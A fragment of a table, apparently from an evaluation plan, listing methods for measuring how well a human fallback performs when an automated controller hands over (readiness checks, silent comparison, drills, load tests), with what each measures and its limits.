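| Readiness check | Posture and gaze | Sensors in the car | Cannot show attention or skill |
| Silent comparison | Competence gap on single decisions | Record the primary controller's unused answers | Some outcomes stay unknown |
| Simulated continuation | What the primary controller might have done next | Recreate the scene at the handover | Repeats errors in the recording or the model |
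| Random assignment | Competence gap in real use | Leave some deferred cases with the primary controller | Often too dangerous, so it may cover only the safer cases |
| Comparison at the trigger | Competence gap at the threshold | Compare cases just either side | Misses the cases far beyond it |
| Unannounced drill | Performance from a cold start | Insert cases with known answers | People may learn to recognise the drills |
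| Load test | Delay and errors under many calls | Replay a surge at rising rates | The next surge may be of a different kind |
| 99th percentile | How slow the slowest people are | Test hundreds of people once each | Small samples miss the slowest |
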